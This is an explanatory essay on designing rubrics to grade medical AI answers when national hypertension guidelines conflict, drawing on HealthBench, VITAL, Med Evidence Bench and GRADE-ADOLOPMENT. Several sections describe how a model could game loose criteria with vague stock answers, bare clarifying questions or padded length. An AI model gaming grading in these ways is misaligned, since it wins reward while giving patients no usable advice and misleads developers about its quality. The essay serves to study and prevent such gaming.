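Some medical AI systems openly rely on guidelines. According to Kaul and Khurshid, the treatment-planning part of Google's AMIE research system searches only for clinical guidelines and cites them. A citation lets the patient or doctor see which country's advice they are getting, but not why the system chose that guideline over another.

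## Can one rubric accept several guidelines without rewarding vague answers?

A rubric can accept answers that follow different guidelines, so a developer doesn't have to choose one guideline for every patient. But a criterion loose enough to accept opposite advice may also accept an answer that gives no useful advice.

The 52-year-old with a blood pressure of 134/84 is a good test case. This patient is at low risk, has tried six months of lifestyle change, and asks whether to start medication. The criteria and answers below are invented. Each criterion starts at seven points, and a model could exploit the first draft of every one.

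### Accept any current guideline

The simplest criterion is "Gives advice on medication that agrees with a current guideline". It removes the contradiction by rewarding both the American recommendation to start a drug and the British practice of waiting.

But "Your blood pressure is too high, so start medication" would earn seven points even if the patient lived in Leeds. Advice to wait would also earn seven, so the criterion doesn't reward the model for moving away from its default, which is often American.

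A tighter criterion is "Recommends for or against starting a drug now, names the guideline behind the advice, and applies its threshold and conditions correctly". A patient in Leeds could then at least see that the advice came from an American guideline. The rubric also needs a dated list of accepted guidelines, or an answer could earn the points with American guidance from before 2025.

The grader needs instructions too. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) instructs it to check whether an answer justifies its choice between conflicting sources, rather than mark the answer as inconsistent just because they conflict. The report also warns that a claim isn't false just because a source doesn't mention it. An answer should therefore fail if it cites NICE's lack of a recommendation at 134/84 as evidence that a drug would be harmful.

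### Name the disagreement

A rubric writer who doesn't want to favour any country's guideline might reward an answer that "Explains that guidelines disagree about medication at this reading". The easiest way to meet this criterion is to say "Guidelines differ, so ask your doctor", which is true but gives the patient almost no information.

The criterion should require an answer to state how the guidelines differ: "Says that the American guideline recommends starting a drug at 130/80 if lifestyle change fails and that the British one recommends drugs only from 140/90, and tells the patient what to do next". A model can't meet this with a stock sentence that fits any medical question.

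### Ask where the patient lives

If the criterion is "Asks which country the patient lives in", the reply "Which country do you live in?" earns full marks with no medical content.

Model-written rubrics can have this weakness on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues publish a sample rubric from their generator for a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble who asks how many more years they can expect to live. Three of its criteria, worth 23 of the 69 positive points, reward only asking questions. A reply that asked those questions kindly, gave no life expectancy and told the person to see a doctor could earn 41 points, even after a three-point penalty for saying nothing about heart health. None of the criteria rewards asking about the patient's country.

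Clarifying questions matter to physicians. When Chen and colleagues removed the step that works out what the user needs and what information is missing, their rubrics' coverage of what HealthBench's physicians had asked for fell by 14.6 percentage points, a larger drop than from removing any other step.

A better criterion is "If the conversation doesn't show where the patient gets care, asks, and in the same reply advises continuing with diet and exercise and having another check". That advice is sound in every country, so the patient can act on it even if they never reply. The first clause stops the model from asking a patient who has already mentioned their GP in Leeds. Reducing the criterion to two points would keep it from outweighing the medical advice.

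### Keep paired criteria

A rubric can also contain both the American and the British criterion and apply only the one for the country the patient names. Bergamaschi and colleagues' paired test cases work similarly.

Suppose the patient mentions Leeds, so the grader applies the criterion "Explains that medication is not recommended at this reading". A model could answer, "In the United States you would start a drug, but in Britain you would not." This answer could satisfy either criterion in the pair, but it leaves the patient to work out which rule applies.

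The British criterion could instead read "Tells the patient that medication is not recommended for them because the reading is below 140/90, without leaving them to choose between countries". An answer that mentions the American view should still pass, as long as the advice is clear.

A model can give the right advice while relying on the wrong guideline. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which tests whether models follow an organisation's own decision process, found that in one domain models had similar accuracy despite very different process scores. A model could likewise tell a patient in Leeds to wait before starting drugs because it had learned old American guidance. The threshold in the criterion would not reveal this, because the old guidance also recommended drugs for low-risk patients only from 140/90. Requiring the answer to name NICE as its source would make the mistake easier to catch.

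If the patient names no country, neither half of the pair applies and the rubric needs one or more of the other wordings.

### An answer that meets the tighter criteria

The tighter criteria still allow a short, definite answer to a patient who hasn't named a country:

> You can reasonably hold off on medication for now. Britain's NICE recommends drugs only from 140/90, while the American Heart Association recommends starting now because your reading is still above 130/80. At your low risk, no trial has shown that a drug would prevent a heart attack or stroke. I'd suggest keeping up the diet and exercise and having another check in a few months. Which country do you get your care in?

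| Answer | First drafts it meets | Tighter criteria it meets |
|---|---|---|
| "Your blood pressure is too high, so start medication." | Any guideline | None |
| "Guidelines differ, so ask your doctor." | Disagreement | None |
| "Which country do you live in?" | Country | None |
| The answer quoted above | All three | All three |

If the patient then replies "Chicago", the American half of the pair applies and the model should recommend a drug.

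Tighter criteria can also be unfair. HealthBench's grader requires an answer to meet every part of a criterion, so an answer that explained the disagreement well but left out a threshold would get none of the seven points. The rubric writer could split the criterion, giving two points for each guideline's position and three for telling the patient what to do next. An answer that said only that guidelines differ would still earn nothing.

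A model can help check the wording, but it shouldn't be the only reviewer. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the drafting model found contradictions within rubrics, but Hisada and colleagues report that only the physicians caught criteria that demanded too much detail.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers had already described several ways for a model to handle disagreement between people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

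| Kind | What the model does | For the 52-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Explains the American and British positions |
| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies | Follows NICE for a patient in Leeds |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Recommends a drug in 30% of its answers if 30% of doctors would |

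Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. The criterion about naming the disagreement rewards Overton pluralism. Paired criteria reward steerable pluralism, and asking for the user's country lets the model know which country's guideline to follow.

A rubric that accepts any current guideline fits none of the three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues describe. They contrast Overton pluralism, which presents the range of reasonable answers, with picking just one, because the choice may be arbitrary or biased. Defaulting to American guidelines is a bias of this kind.

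Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating how a group of doctors would respond to a survey. It works poorly for an individual patient, who could ask the same question twice and get opposite advice. Sorensen and colleagues caution that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also raises the question of whether the judgements that count should be those of everyone, a country or a smaller group. It describes an opportunity for models that present the range of views within one group. The American mammogram question needs this kind of answer because several guideline bodies disagree even within the United States.

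Presenting a range of answers can create false balance. Sorensen and colleagues define a reasonable answer as one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that a significant share of people would accept. If a rubric writer sets that bar too low, a fringe view can appear beside a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. The sample answer does this in its sentence about trials, which is more informative than a count of the guideline bodies on each side.

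*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present a range of views. An earlier system did this by combining the outputs of several models.

### Why covering more views is not always better

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) provides the main test of these ideas in health, a dataset built from surveys, opinion polls and moral dilemmas. The dataset contains 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, divided among the three kinds of pluralism.

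A program scores Overton pluralism by measuring how many of the values relevant to a situation appear in the answer. For refusing vaccination, for example, the values include health, autonomy and a duty to protect others. The best of eight models covered 41% of the values. Telling a model to be pluralistic usually worked better than a system that drew on several specialised models.

These are conflicts between values, so VITAL can't show whether a model knows which guideline bodies recommend a drug at 134/84. Like a loose criterion, its coverage measure can also give a high score to an answer that mentions many considerations without helping anyone decide between them. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) and *VISPA* (2026), which test newer methods on VITAL, also measure coverage.

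One of VITAL's situations is donating a kidney "when i have only one". Shetty and colleagues compare two answers and judge that the second covers more perspectives. The first mainly advises the person to get medical advice and consider their own health, while the second also brings up selflessness, access to health care and cultural taboos. But a person can't live without a working kidney unless they have dialysis or a transplant, so the answer should focus mainly on that danger, and the extra perspectives could distract from it.

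### The cost of a longer answer

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that presenting a range requires long answers. An answer that covered all five guidelines for the 52-year-old would have to explain several labels for the same reading, two main thresholds and the ESC's allowance for individual discussion. A worried reader could finish it without knowing whether to book an appointment.

Only the American guideline recommends a drug for this patient, so a shorter answer can explain the conflict by naming that guideline and one of the other four.

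Rubrics tend to reward longer answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured this effect in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), using Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese test of 1,536 medical questions. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters.

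That effect is substantial on this test, because the second- and third-ranked of ten models were only 0.029 apart on scenarios built from real laboratory reports, about the difference associated with 500 characters. Some of the increase may be deserved, since asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. The figure doesn't transfer directly to English, because 1,000 Chinese characters hold far more information than 1,000 English letters.

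Zhao and colleagues also calculated adjusted scores that subtract the same 0.058 for every 1,000 characters above a typical length. A 3,000-character answer to a laboratory scenario, where 1,730 is typical, would lose 0.07. That penalty would be a weak deterrent as part of a reward, because a seven-point criterion in a 20-point rubric is worth 0.35. A model could still raise its reward by adding a long list of guideline bodies to meet that criterion. A separate criterion could deduct points for listing bodies that the patient doesn't need to know about.

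Neither VITAL nor Med Evidence Bench includes a survey of what patients would do after reading an answer. Such a survey could compare patients' responses to the short answer above with their responses to one that names all five bodies.

### How Med Evidence Bench records its sources

A developer applying paired criteria has to know which guideline each criterion came from. Med Evidence Bench has 6,411 criteria, and every one that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a source document. The record lists the issuing body, title, year and version, and, where relevant, the region, population, threshold and certainty of the evidence.

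The sources come from a fixed collection of about 40,000 documents in three tiers. Tier A contains current national and international evidence-based guidelines and safety documents from regulators. Tier B contains peer-reviewed consensus statements, and tier C contains textbooks and hospitals' validated procedures. The record stores the tier separately from the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation, so weak evidence is still visible when it comes from a high-tier guideline.

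Physicians write the criteria, and a model checks each one against the collection. It labels the criterion as verified, lacking evidence or not applicable to the case, and the physicians review its findings. The checks cover the patient's age and condition, the units and the country. An American blood pressure criterion applied to a patient in Leeds should therefore fail, even though its source is genuine.

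When several guidelines address the same question, the team compares their populations, conditions and recommendations, including across regions. Independent experts resolve anything that remains unclear. Physicians with a direct conflict of interest, which can include ties to a guideline body, do not take part in the final decision on that criterion.

The tiers alone would not settle the question about 134/84, because the American and British guidelines would both be in tier A. Experts would still have to choose between them, and a developer would need to record the experts' reasons.

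A test with traceable sources can still favor one country's guidelines. Most of the collection is Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that answers based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit. Some criteria required the answer to state a rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the questions didn't ask for sources. The ten models earned an average of 17% of the points for these criteria and 37% for applying evidence to the patient, so some answers probably used the right rule without naming it.

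Listing equivalent guidelines in each record would reduce this problem. For example, a criterion could accept either NICE or WHO as the source for waiting to treat a low-risk patient until their blood pressure reaches 140/90.

Grading takes judgement even with good records. Physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, with a kappa of 0.48 to 0.69. The tighter version of "accept any current guideline" requires this judgement, so graders may score the same answer differently.

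### How guideline panels reuse foreign advice

Guideline bodies have their own method for deciding whether another country's recommendation fits. Schünemann, Wiercioch and colleagues (2017) call it GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, a name that blends "adoption", "adaptation" and "development". A panel examines the judgements behind a foreign recommendation, then adopts it unchanged, adapts it or develops a new one.

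In a test in Saudi Arabia, panels used the method to produce 226 recommendations in two rounds that took about ten months of working time. The panels adopted advice against starting dialysis early. They adapted Canadian advice on breast screening by reversing it, conditionally recommending screening for women in their forties because they presumed that younger Saudi women had a higher risk. Britain's NICE had made no recommendation on a treatment for heart attacks because the evidence was insufficient, but a Saudi panel found two newer trials and developed its own recommendation.

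A record should include the reason for a change, as the reversal of the Canadian advice shows. The panel presumed that the risk was higher, so the case for the reversal would weaken if better data contradicted this.

Panels adapted or newly developed the vast majority of the 226 recommendations, partly because the original guidelines rarely explained their judgements in enough detail. In *GRADE Guidance 39*, an update to the method, Akl, Darzi and colleagues urge panels to publish their judgements so that others can reuse them. Rubric writers face the same difficulty with HealthBench because its criteria don't record a source.

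A simpler version needs only a few people. In *GRADE-ADOLOPMENT of hyperthyroidism treatment guidelines for a Pakistani context*, two senior specialists independently marked each recommendation in an American guideline as "adopt", "adapt" or "exclude", and the head of their section helped to settle disagreements. Two physicians could review an American rubric for British use in the same way:

| American criterion | Decision | British criterion |
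|---|---|---|
| Advises continuing with a healthy diet and exercise | Adopt | Same |
| Advises urgent care for a reading of 180/120 or more with symptoms such as chest pain | Adopt | Same |
| Advises regular blood pressure monitoring | Adapt | Advises another measurement within five years, preferably sooner |
| Recommends starting medication | Adapt by reversing | Explains that medication is not recommended because the reading is below 140/90 |
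| None | Develop anew | Explains that a British diagnosis also requires a home or daytime average of at least 135/85 |

The method produces advice for one country at a time, so it can provide the advice for both countries in a pair but can't be used to determine what to tell a patient whose country is unknown.

A Tunisian team that adapted European breast screening advice recommends separating judgements about health effects from judgements about local factors. Panels in other countries are more likely to change the judgements about local factors, according to *Contextual differences considered in the Tunisian ADOLOPMENT of the European guidelines*. The same separation would help a rubric writer see which parts of a criterion to reconsider for a new country.

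### A record for one criterion

The record below covers the American half of the blood pressure pair. It adds the adoption decision and the conditions for using the criterion to the kind of information Med Evidence Bench stores. The source text comes from the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the 2025 guideline. The points and the rules for using the criterion are illustrative.

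| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Recommends starting a drug and continuing with lifestyle change, because six months of effort have not brought the reading below 130/80 |
| Points | +7 |
| Apply when | The patient gets care in the United States |
| If no country is stated | Use the criteria on naming the disagreement and asking for the country |
| Issuing body | AHA and ACC, with 11 other American organisations |
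| Version | 2025 guideline, published online on 14 August 2025 |
| Region | United States |
| Population | Adults with a ten-year PREVENT risk below 7.5% and no cardiovascular disease, previous stroke, diabetes or chronic kidney disease |
| Threshold | Average of 130/80 or higher after three to six months of lifestyle change |
| Source text | "remains ≥130/80 mm Hg after an initial 3- to 6-month trial" of changes in lifestyle |
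| Source tier | A |
| Strength of recommendation | Class 1, the strongest |
| Certainty of evidence | Middle rating |
| Health effects | Fewer people reach 140/90; no trial shows fewer heart attacks or strokes in low-risk people at this level |
| Local factors | American doctors use the PREVENT calculator and are likely to know this guideline |
| Other regions | NICE, the ESC, WHO and the Japanese society do not generally recommend a drug for this patient |
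| Use in a British rubric | Adapt by reversing; replace with the paired NICE criterion |
| Answer that must fail | "Guidelines differ, so ask your doctor." |
| Review when | The AHA and ACC revise the guideline, or a trial reports on heart attacks and strokes in low-risk people |
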